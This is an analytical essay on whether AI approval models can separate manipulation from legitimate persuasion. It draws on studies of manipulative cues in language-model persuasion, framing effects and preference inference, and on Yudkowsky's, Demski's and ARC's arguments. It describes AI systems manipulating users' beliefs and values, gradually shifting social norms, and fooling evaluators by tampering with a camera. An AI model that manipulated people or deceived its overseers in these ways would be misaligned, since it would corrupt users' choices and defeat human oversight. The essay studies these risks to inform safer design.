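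Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using manipulative cues more often doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. The policy results support this, since the cue rate more than tripled with little effect on beliefs. But the researchers did not measure cue rates in finance or health. They also tested whether people who already leaned towards the model's side came to hold their view more strongly. The manipulative version strengthened these views significantly more in both finance and health. Overall, the two versions differed significantly in three of the six comparisons of belief, each time in favour of manipulation.

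The cues also don't have a consistent effect. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are only correlations. For instance, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

These results don't show how much of the persuasion was illegitimate. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate people the model manipulated from people it persuaded with a good argument. They suggest that in finance, a conversation may simply have helped participants engage with the technical details. Results also varied by country. People in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to commit money in the policy and health experiments,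 even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

The eight cues also cover less than the definition of manipulation does. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the assistant's accurate statistic would probably not count. Flattery and leaving out relevant facts are not on the list. Every group in the experiments received one-sided information, including the people who read cards. This measure would therefore miss the third flood case, and the 8.8% figure doesn't include anything like it.

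Even the cues on the list are hard to identify. A language model judge counted them, and it agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set, drawn from messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts then reviewed a small sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.15 with the language model and −0.046 with the ordinary raters. The harder set deliberately included borderline messages, so these figures are weak evidence about typical ones. They show, however, that people given the same written definitions can still disagree about where manipulation begins.

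### Byrnes's argument

Better instructions for raters might reduce this disagreement. But Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that nobody has found a principled line between manipulation and good counsel, and that there may not be one.

People's goals are unsettled. Someone who hasn't decided what she wants from the next 20 years has no fixed goals for an adviser to serve, and the adviser's remarks will help to form them. Requiring honesty doesn't prevent this, because true information can also change what people want. An AI system that pushes a person towards a new goal could therefore say much the same things as one that helps her discover it.

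People still feel that manipulation differs from legitimate persuasion, and Byrnes attributes this feeling to their ideas about free will. They tend to picture a free choice as starting with the chooser, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they trace the action only as far as Ahmed.

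But Ahmed's wishes also have causes, including his upbringing, his surroundings and the hormone that makes him hungry. We can overlook most of them because we can't predict him in detail. The better an observer can predict him, the harder it is to say where outside causes end and his own will begins. To an AI system with an excellent model of Ahmed, a frank conversation and a clever trick would both be actions with foreseeable effects on what he wants. Byrnes expects advanced systems to reason with models this accurate, and he worries that a desire not to manipulate people would then stop restraining them.

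Byrnes takes limited comfort from the argument that an AI system could perhaps be helpful despite confused ideas about free will, as people are. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but if he worked at NASA, he would calculate its path by other means. An AI system might similarly keep the ordinary concept of manipulation but plan with a better model of people. He also observes that people who become good at influencing others rarely think of themselves as manipulators, and prefer words like "inspiration" and "leadership".

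This worry comes from his research on AI systems with motives loosely based on human ones, and he declines to comment on language models. He imagines a system that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. The system might gradually shift the norms until people accepted a future devoted only to pleasure, and it might regard each step as helpful advice. He isn't sure this would happen.

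A reader replying to Byrnes points out that some manipulation can be described without mentioning free will. In these cases, one party says things that are false or only partly true, the other predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it, and the action serves the first party's aims. Byrnes answers that he meant the discussion of free will as background, and that his case rests more on the failure of the precise definitions others have proposed. The reader's point still matters, because Hugh will be wrong about plan B if he doesn't know about the neighbouring village, however well the assistant can predict him. Better prediction doesn't blur the difference between true and false beliefs, but it could make it harder to distinguish good from bad ways of changing what Hugh cares about when he has all his facts right.

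### Attempts at a formal definition

Byrnes was looking for a definition exact enough that a powerful system could pursue it without exploiting a gap between the words and what people meant. The researcher John Wentworth calls this a "True Name".

In 2024, the AI researcher Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, since that can change people's values in ways they would welcome. Byrnes objected that telling people plain facts would also incur the penalty.

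Harms replied that he did worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But he distinguished values, meaning what a person wants for its own sake, from plans for achieving them. Under his proposal, an AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change only his plan to go there. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

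Harms's reply still allows most everyday advice. If Hugh already cares about the neighbouring village, telling him about the water would change only his choice of plan. But the rule would also exclude moral arguments that change what people care about. Someone who has never thought about pigs may be glad to have learned how farms treat them, yet the rule would treat the resulting change in her values as manipulation.

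Byrnes also considers using as the baseline what a person would decide with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved her towards that decision, and manipulating her if it moved her away. He thinks this idea deserves consideration, but he doubts that unlimited reflection has a definite result, and again doesn't know how to train an AI to meet this standard.

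A different approach would make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting, so that it provides relevant information without choosing it to produce a particular conclusion. This fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well, and it would rule out selecting facts to favour plan B. Byrnes rejects this approach because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands. He wants an AI that notices where people are confused and looks for better explanations. That means trying to change their beliefs, and beliefs affect desires.

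As a compromise, one commenter proposes that the AI try to make people understand the evidence but not try to affect their final verdict. Another suggests checking whether the result depends on the listener. If an AI wants everyone to choose pink ponies and adapts its arguments until each person does, an observer can predict the outcome without knowing anything about the people. With genuine advice, different people should often reach different conclusions. This check would need exceptions for questions with one right answer, but a developer could test for it by giving the flood assistant simulated users with different priorities and seeing whether they all choose B.

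Limiting the AI's overall impact on the world is less promising. The hope is that changing someone's goals has unusually large consequences, so an AI that avoided large consequences would leave people's goals alone. But good advice can also change someone's life, as Byrnes points out, so a limit on impact would rule out such advice along with manipulation.

Byrnes also criticises Jacob Cannell's proposal to build AI that maximises human empowerment, roughly people's ability to achieve whatever goals they turn out to have. Byrnes understood Cannell to be suggesting that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and then extend the same protection to people. Cannell replied that this was a misreading, and that the passage concerned the mathematical details of defining empowerment. He agreed, however, that empowerment is not the same as freedom from manipulation. Manipulating people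 might be the best way for an AI to empower them, much as parents sometimes manipulate their children. Cannell thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, which may be a fair defence of his proposal but does not solve the problem Byrnes raised.

### If the difference is a matter of degree

Although these definitions fail, a working one may still exist, and some cases are clear without one. Lying to Hugh about the deaths would be manipulation on almost any account, and answering his question about the cost of plan A would not. Several commenters on Byrnes's essay argue that people can judge the cases in between well enough for practical purposes, and Byrnes's proposal about imagined approval also relies on human judgement.

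The timing of that judgement matters. Byrnes notes that asking people afterwards won't work, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be happy about it. Consent in advance is better but not sufficient. As one commenter observes, some people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated by it. Another suggests telling the AI to report anything it does that the user might consider manipulative, so that the user can object. But the AI could influence the user beforehand so that they no longer mind by the time it reports a step. A standard that the user sets before the conversation is harder to weaken.

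A developer who wants to prohibit manipulation would also have to set a limit on it, and a system trained to win approval would tend to go up to that limit. Suppose the rule is that no single message may raise Hugh's rating of a plan by more than 0.05 through wording alone. Six messages could then raise his rating of plan B from 0.55 to 0.85, the full effect of the emotive wording, without breaking the rule. The limit would have to apply to the whole conversation, and perhaps to months of conversations.

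Even then, the size of the change would be a poor guide to whether a message is manipulative. Telling Hugh about the neighbouring village might lower his rating of plan B from 0.55 to 0.40, the same rating he reaches after a day's reflection. A strict limit on how far a message can move his rating would block that message along with the manipulative ones.

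## Which approval should the model predict?

Any limit on how far an AI system may shift Hugh's rating has to be measured from a starting rating. Hugh rates plan B 0.55 when it is described plainly, 0.85 when it is described emotively, and 0.40 after a day's reflection. A developer has to decide which of these ratings an approval model should predict, and the choice affects which plan the model scores highest.

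### Four possible targets

The easiest target is the approval people reported, whatever wording each proposal had. Plan A had emotive wording in 20% of past cases, so its average rating was 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.71. Plan B had emotive wording in 80% of cases and averaged 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.79. B ranks higher only because it had emotive wording much more often.

A developer could instead fix the conditions and predict how Hugh would rate every plan in plain wording. Plan A would then win by 0.70 to 0.55. Fixed conditions stop a plan from gaining an advantage because its supporters use more emotive wording, but the developer still has to choose the conditions. If emotive wording were the standard, B would win by 0.85 to 0.75. If Hugh saw each plan half the time in each wording, A would win by only 0.725 to 0.70.

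The developer could also count only approval that holds under every frame. Hugh prefers A when both plans are worded plainly and B when both are worded emotively, so this target favours neither plan. The remaining target, considered approval, favours A by 0.72 to 0.40.

| Target | Plan A | Plan B | Favours | How a developer could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported approval as given | 0.71 | 0.79 | B | From past ratings |
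| Reported approval, always in plain wording | 0.70 | 0.55 | A | By collecting new ratings, or from past ones if the records include the wording |
| Approval that holds under every frame | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Neither | Only for the frames someone has tried |
| Considered approval | 0.72 | 0.40 | A | By giving Hugh facts and time, one plan at a time |

No number of trials can prove that a preference holds under every frame, because someone can always write another version of the proposal, and a single reversal is enough to show that the preference doesn't hold. Considered approval is observable in principle, but each rating takes a day of Hugh's time, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant. A developer could probably collect these ratings only for a small sample.

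### Is there a frame-free approval to find?

Hugh may not have an opinion of plan B that is independent of how he is asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when someone asks.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research and applies it to AI. People can express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. A developer who asks Hugh for comparisons may therefore learn something different from one who asks him for scores, even if both use the same wording. Answering can also change what people want. After choosing between two things, people tend to like the one they picked more and the other less, especially if their preference was weak beforehand. If an emotive proposal gets Hugh to approve plan B today, he may like B more tomorrow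 because he approved it.

Some ratings are less malleable because they reflect firmly held preferences. But when people face an unfamiliar choice, such as one between two technical flood plans, they may have no earlier opinion to uncover, even with a better question.

Economists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to work out which policies would benefit people who choose inconsistently. Many treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification".

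Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists blame the shell for a person's errors, but they do not explain how the inner agent thinks. In one experiment the paper discusses, students who had just received a coffee mug gave a median selling price of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or cash, so the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

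They make the same point about workers who chose a free snack for the following week. The workers picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't settle whether the worker should have an apple or a Mars bar.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a right answer. If two companies supply the same energy, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Hugh's choice is partly like this, because he may be wrong about what plan B costs or where it would send the water. But he can't look up how much he should care about the neighbouring village.

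*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against this criticism by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be coherent, they don't require a hidden reasoner who produces them. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine how much the mug is worth to a student. She would be just as coherent if she valued it at $3.12 in both situations as if she valued it at $7.12 in both.

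Considered approval resembles a purified preference, but it doesn't require an inner agent. After a day's reflection, Hugh has the same psychology as before, but he has more facts and is less hurried, and someone can record the rating he gives. A developer can aim to predict that rating without claiming that Hugh held it all along, but then needs some other reason to prefer it to Hugh's earlier ratings.

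### When people answer the same question again

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when the wording stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this by showing participants two hypothetical patients at a time and asking which one should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained from a transplant.

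The study invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The main results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

Participants departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. Someone who flipped a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time, depending on how many sessions they completed. On the hardest comparisons, participants departed from theirs more than half as often as that.

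The figures also include repeats within a session, so not all of this reflects changes of mind from one day to the next. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions each time, to stop participants recognising the repeats. Some people may have been responding to the new layout, which would be a framing effect.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models from different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for people who were stable by both. In three of four tests, the error rate for the unstable group also rose with time since training.

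An approval model would have to treat some kinds of change differently from others. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should learn from their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of weighing eight features, and the model should learn from their earlier answers instead. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

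### Rankings that no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge what is better for people without deciding what they really want. Their method follows a person's choices when those choices agree and makes no judgment when they conflict.

Like Salant and Rubinstein, they pair each set of options with the conditions of the choice, such as the wording, the default option or the time of the decision. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never picks y in a relevant situation where x is also available.

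This rule leaves Hugh's two plans unranked, but it can rank others. Suppose a third plan, C, gets 0.30 in plain wording and 0.60 in emotive wording. Plan A always gets at least 0.70, and Hugh therefore prefers A to C however each plan is worded, so A P* C.

Hugh always prefers B to C when both plans have the same wording. But when B is worded plainly and C emotively, he prefers C by 0.60 to 0.55. If this mixed case is included, B no longer ranks above C.

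Adding frames can remove rankings in this way but can never create new ones between the same options. That is a serious limitation for an AI system that writes its own proposals. If the system found a version of plan C that Hugh rated at 0.80, it would also erase A's lead over C. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if we consider every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choices almost useless as a guide. One remedy they mention is to leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person, but a developer would first need to define manipulation.

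Bernheim and Rangel separate frames from features of the options by considering what would change if someone else made the decision. If a planner is giving a person a red or a green car, the colour means the same thing whoever chooses, so it is a feature of the car. The time at which the person chooses changes meaning when the planner takes over, so it is a frame. The wording of a proposal also seems to be a frame by this test, because Hugh never reads it if Arthur acts without consulting him. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

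Wherever the line is drawn, P* has two useful properties. Its rankings never form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. It also makes as many distinctions as possible without overruling any choice the person made in a relevant situation. This second property limits its use for Hugh, because he picks B when both plans are in emotive wording. B therefore can't count as a mistake under the rule, even though he rates it at 0.40 the next day. A developer could avoid this by counting only the choices Hugh makes after reflection, but the rule gives no reason to do so.

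### Learning from people whom the frame doesn't affect

Another approach is to look for people whose choices don't depend on the frame. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* how to estimate this group's preferences even if each person answers only once and nobody can therefore tell who belongs to it.

Suppose the town asks 2,000 residents to choose between plans A and B. A random half read both plans in plain wording, and 70% of them choose A. The other half read both in emotive wording, and 45% choose A. The emotive wording evidently makes people more likely to choose B.

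Residents who choose A despite the emotive wording would presumably also choose it in plain wording, so about 45% of residents prefer A under both. Similarly, the 30% who choose B in plain wording would presumably also choose it in emotive wording. These two groups make up 75% of residents, and 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% of them prefer A. The remaining 25% choose A in plain wording and B in emotive wording, as Hugh does.

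The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The wording affects which plan residents choose, but not which one they actually prefer.
- The two groups are alike apart from the wording they read, which random assignment ensures on average.
- Residents who would choose the same plan in both wordings really do prefer it.
- The emotive wording never moves anyone from B to A.

The last assumption could easily fail, because some residents may dislike emotional appeals so much that they choose A in protest. They would look like people who always choose A if they read the emotive version, and like people who always choose B if they read the plain one. Counting them as consistent pulls the estimate towards an even split, so A's true share among the consistent residents would be at least 60%.

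The 60% figure also doesn't measure the preferences of residents like Hugh. The share of the town that really prefers A could be anywhere from 45%, if all of them prefer B, to 70%, if all of them prefer A. Without the assumption that emotive wording pushes everyone the same way, the range widens to between 15% and 100%.

A researcher could narrow the range by assuming that people swayed by the wording have the same preferences as people who aren't swayed but share characteristics such as education. That assumption can be risky, because people who respond to a frame may want different things from people who ignore it. In a study of workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' wish to enrol was strongly related to how much the default option influenced them.

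They also suggest experiments that make some people easier to influence without changing what they prefer. For example, researchers could ask a random group to memorise a ten-digit number before choosing. If the distraction makes more residents follow the wording, comparing the consistent residents with and without the distraction would reveal what those extra residents prefer. It would not reveal the preferences of residents who follow the wording even when undistracted.

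The assumption that consistent people choose correctly is harder to check. If neither version of the proposal mentions that plan B would send water towards the neighbouring village, a resident might choose B both times because she doesn't know this. Her choice would then be counted as a real preference for B. The method removes errors caused by differences between the frames in the experiment, but not errors that occur under all of them.

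### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an AI system could not avoid such assumptions just by observing Hugh for a long time. Even if it knew exactly what he would do in every situation, they argue, it could not work out both his preferences and his biases.

In their setup, a person has a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer who knows π still has to work out p and R, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Applied to Hugh's choices between the two plans, their construction gives explanations like these:

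| What Hugh wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Good flood protection, which A provides | He usually chooses well, but emotive wording can mislead him |
| Bad flood protection | He usually chooses badly by his own standards, except when emotive wording happens to correct him |
| Nothing at all | He picks A in plain wording and B in emotive wording, whatever he wants |
| To make exactly the choices he does make | He always picks what he wants most |
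| To avoid making exactly those choices | He always picks what he wants least |

All five explanations predict the same choices, and further observation can't distinguish them, because each can be extended to match anything Hugh does. Most people would find the first plausible and the others silly.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for any pair that fits Hugh's behaviour already contains everything needed to describe what he does, because running the planner on the reward function produces his policy. A few more lines can turn that program into "he wants nothing and behaves like this", so this explanation is almost as short as the shortest possible one. Similar short additions produce the last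 two explanations in the table.

This reasoning assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but that would amount to building the answer into the language.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate compared with wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as rational, so choosing one account of it requires extra information.

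The conclusion depends only partly on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the second explanation, adds very little to the program. An AI system therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Hugh wants good flood protection or the opposite.

One reply is that a few modest assumptions about people would rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. They point out that people regularly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. For their judgements to agree, people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

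Further evidence might come from seeing how a person reaches a decision. They illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and think she will lose. We could tell which if we could see how she decided. But we would first have to know what the steps in her reasoning meant, and with a human brain that is a hard problem in itself.

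A modest assumption might be that Hugh's ratings reflect his wishes better when he has more facts and more time. Under that assumption, his ratings after a day's reflection suggest that he prefers A. This assumption is reasonable, but the designer has to supply it, because it concerns which ratings to trust and no quantity of ratings could confirm that.

An approval model doesn't need a full account of what Hugh wants. To predict how he would respond to plain wording, or after a day, it only has to predict his behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer perfect knowledge of behaviour. Their result matters when a developer claims that one of these predictions represents what Hugh really wants.

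### How long should Hugh think?

Christiano proposes specifying a process of reflection and accepting its result. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he says that defining "reflection" is a tricky philosophical problem. But he finds an explicit process based on human behaviour more promising than treating people as rational agents and inferring their values. In Arthur's case, Hugh would come to understand the situation and think for a few hours.

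Christiano keeps the process short partly because of what longer reflection might involve. To judge an entire future, he writes, people would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become "radically different and wiser people". It isn't clear that Hugh should defer to the person he would become. If centuries of thought led him to care less about his town, his present self might see this as a loss of values rather than better judgement.

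Judging a single action is easier, as in the example of the two boxes, because Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. But this gets harder as Arthur learns more, and a few hours might not be enough for Hugh to catch up. Christiano suggests that other AI systems could help, and considers relatively short interactions, perhaps a week long, as a practical form of reflection. He leaves open whether such interactions would inform people well enough. The AI systems might also influence Hugh's verdict, since they would have to choose which facts to show him and how to describe them.

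Reflection may remove framing effects less reliably than the running example suggests. Hugh settles on 0.40 for plan B whichever wording he reads first, but real people's final ratings might still depend on the wording. A developer could test this by randomly assigning people to read the plain or the emotive version, then giving everyone the same facts and a day to think. If the two groups still rated the plan differently, the framing effect would have persisted despite reflection. Research on constructed preferences gives some reason to expect this, particularly if people had to commit to an initial rating.

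More thought doesn't necessarily make people more consistent either. In the kidney study, participants who took longer over their decisions were slightly less stable, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for how difficult each comparison was for them. This doesn't show that thinking causes instability, since people may slow down when they are torn, but it does mean that taking longer to decide is weak evidence of a settled view.

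Considered approval also depends on how long Hugh reflects. He might give plan B 0.40 after a day, 0.50 after a week of talking to engineers and 0.35 after a month of talking to people in the neighbouring village. These further figures are invented, but more reflection won't necessarily make his ratings settle, and Byrnes doubts that unlimited reflection has a definite result. "Considered approval" doesn't refer to a single number until someone chooses a duration and a set of facts.

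A developer can still make that choice openly and use the resulting ratings to compare targets that are easier to collect. Hugh's ratings under plain wording differ from his ratings after a day by 0.02 for plan A and 0.15 for plan B. His ratings under emotive wording differ by 0.03 and 0.45, so plain wording is the better substitute for these two plans. Emotive wording could come closer for other plans, so the developer would need a sample of considered ratings before deciding which conditions to hold fixed.

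## Does an accurate predictor have to include manipulable factors?

A developer can collect only a few of Hugh's considered ratings, so an approval model will probably learn mostly from his reported ratings. To predict those accurately, the model may have to learn what sways Hugh as well as what he values, even if nobody intended it to.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that reproduces their ratings will reproduce the errors too, so it will misdescribe what they want. He concludes that the best explanation of people's ratings is a psychological one, which correctly predicts the higher scores they give when they make these errors.

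The argument has four premises:

- Ratings depend on manipulable factors as well as on the option.
- The dependence is regular, so the same factor tends to shift ratings in the same way.
- Training favours whatever reduces the error in predicting ratings, whether or not it has anything to do with the option's merits.
- The model has enough data and capacity to find the pattern.

Yudkowsky presents this as a fact about the world rather than a flaw in a particular learning method, so a better learner would find the pattern sooner.

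His Arbital page *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* has an example in which a user teaches an AI system the concept "strawberry" by labelling objects. She slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains that label, so to predict the labels as accurately as possible, the system has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. If some objects merely look like strawberries, it also needs a model of what makes a person believe that something is one. The look-alikes matter more in practice because a convincing fake can fool the user every time, while people slip on banana peels so rarely that a model would lose little accuracy by ignoring the peels.

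In item 21 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that a learner can correct false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but that nothing corrects goals that fit the training cases and are wrong elsewhere. An approval model that leaves out flattery will mispredict the ratings of flattering answers, and training will fix that. Once the model predicts those inflated ratings perfectly, training has nothing to fix, even though the developer wanted something else.

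### How much accuracy the wording adds

A frame-blind model predicts a rating from the option alone. A frame-aware model takes the frame as a separate input. To compare them, let y be the rating, x the option and f the frame, and measure each model by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. The best frame-blind prediction is the option's average rating, E[y | x]. The best frame-aware prediction is the average for that option in that frame, E[y | x, f]. The difference between their errors is

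MSE(blind) − MSE(aware) = E over x of Var over f of E[y | x, f].

The right-hand side is the between-frame variance of an option's mean rating, with each frame weighted by how common it is, averaged over all options. The formula follows from the law of total variance, which divides the variance of an option's ratings into variance between frames and variance within frames. Knowing the frame removes only the variance between frames.

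With two frames, the variance is the product of their shares in the past data and the squared difference between their mean ratings. For Hugh's two plans, that gives:

- Plan A: 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.70)² = 0.0004
- Plan B: 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.55)² = 0.0144

The plans are equally common, so knowing the wording lowers the mean squared error by 0.0074. Nearly all of that reduction comes from plan B, where the wording matters most.

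Ignoring the frame never improves the best possible predictor, because the error this adds is a variance, which can't be negative. A model trained on limited data could still do worse with the frame as an extra input.

We can also ask how well a third model would do if it knew exactly what Hugh would think after a day's reflection, and predicted that:

| What the model predicts | Plan A | Plan B | Mean squared error, beyond the spread within each frame |
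|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the frame Hugh saw | 0.70 or 0.75 | 0.55 or 0.85 | 0 |
| Average rating over all frames | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.0074 |
| Considered approval | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.0835 |

The model of considered approval has more than ten times the error of the frame-blind model, because Hugh's reported ratings of plan B are much higher than his considered rating. Training on reported ratings would steer the model away from the answer the developer probably wants. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that people who grade an AI system's behaviour would tend to select against a truly well-intentioned system, even in familiar situations, because it probably wouldn't tell them everything they most wanted to hear.

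It matters that the errors are "compactly describable" because an improvement of 0.0074 may otherwise be too small for a learner to notice. Better predictions make it possible to record the same data in fewer bits. Suppose that Hugh's ratings within each frame follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), so the variance is 0.04. Knowing the wording then raises the log-likelihood by 0.0074 / (2 × 0.04) = 0.0925 per rating, which saves about 0.13 bits.

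It takes about 15 bits to specify, to two decimal places, how much emotive wording changes the rating of each plan. A learner that balances simplicity against accuracy would therefore include the wording after about 115 ratings. This assumes someone has already marked each proposal as plain or emotive. Learning to recognise emotive wording from scratch would take much more data, but a learner that starts as a language model can probably recognise it already.

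### Demski's labelling hypothesis

Four years before Yudkowsky's list, the AI researcher Abram Demski described a related problem that doesn't depend on regular errors. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), he imagines developers teaching a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If the system judges success by what its camera shows, it could meet that standard by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The developers could label such tricks as failures, but they can't anticipate every one.

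A better design would first learn a model of the physical world, purely by trying to predict it. A separate classifier would then learn which physical situations count as building a bridge. Such a system should reject a new trick with a video for the right reason, since the plan doesn't involve building a bridge.

People supplied the labels, so "what people labelled as building a bridge" fits the data at least as well as the intended hypothesis, and it is also a hypothesis about the physical world. If people mislabelled a share m of the examples, the true concept differs from the labels in that share of cases, while the hypothesis about labelling matches every label. The true concept fits equally well only if m is zero, and it never fits better.

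More negative examples don't help here. To refute the hypothesis, the developers would need an example they had labelled as both a bridge and something else.

Demski means the hypothesis to refer literally to the particular situations that people labelled for this system, not to whatever they would label in future, so it would be useless for a new bridge. One reader compares it to overfitting, as when a system that learned the piano in a green room concludes that pianos can only be played in green rooms. For approval models, the more relevant hypothesis is the broader "what Hugh would rate highly", which also covers new plans.

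If the developer only wants to predict Hugh's reported ratings, that broader hypothesis is correct. It becomes a problem when the developer hopes that a model of reported ratings will also model considered approval or good flood protection.

### Telling the truth or simulating belief

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine the same contrast in a system that answers questions. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another model predicts how people would judge the resulting video. The system then chooses the actions with the best predicted judgement. But the diamond could look safe on video because someone had replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera.

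To predict what a compromised camera will show, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, therefore considers adding a "reporter" that would use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The researchers would train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases that people can't follow. ARC says the core difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

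Training could produce a "direct translator", which converts what the system has inferred into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions. If people answered every training question correctly, the two would behave identically in training. A single wrong answer would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistake.

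Careful labelling can shrink this advantage but not reverse it. If people gave 20 wrong answers out of 10,000, a perfect translator would disagree with 0.2% of the training data, and a perfect simulator with none.

In Hugh's case, a direct translator would report that plan B sends water towards a neighbouring village. A human simulator would report what Hugh believes after reading the proposal, which depends on whether the proposal mentions the village and how prominently. Its reports would therefore depend on these manipulable factors without anyone adding them as inputs.

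The two kinds of reporter are easiest to describe in a simplified setting, where the AI and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real systems are messier. They were looking for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they found one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find when the labels contain no mistakes.

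### Are the errors regular?

There is good evidence that manipulable factors affect ratings. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2024) used language models to generate answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed how often people reported factual errors in it. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs disproportionately more assertive, which suggests that training picks up this influence.

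Some inconsistency is too irregular to learn, however. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the average for the nuclear reactor request differed by almost 15 points between the two wordings. If the wordings were equally common, knowing which one a rater saw would reduce the mean squared error by about 0.0056 on a 0-to-1 rating scale, close to the figure in Hugh's example. For the request about finding weaknesses in an app, where individual raters' changes largely cancelled out, the reduction would be only 0.00003. A model that predicted each rater separately could reduce the error more, provided the same people always moved in the same direction.

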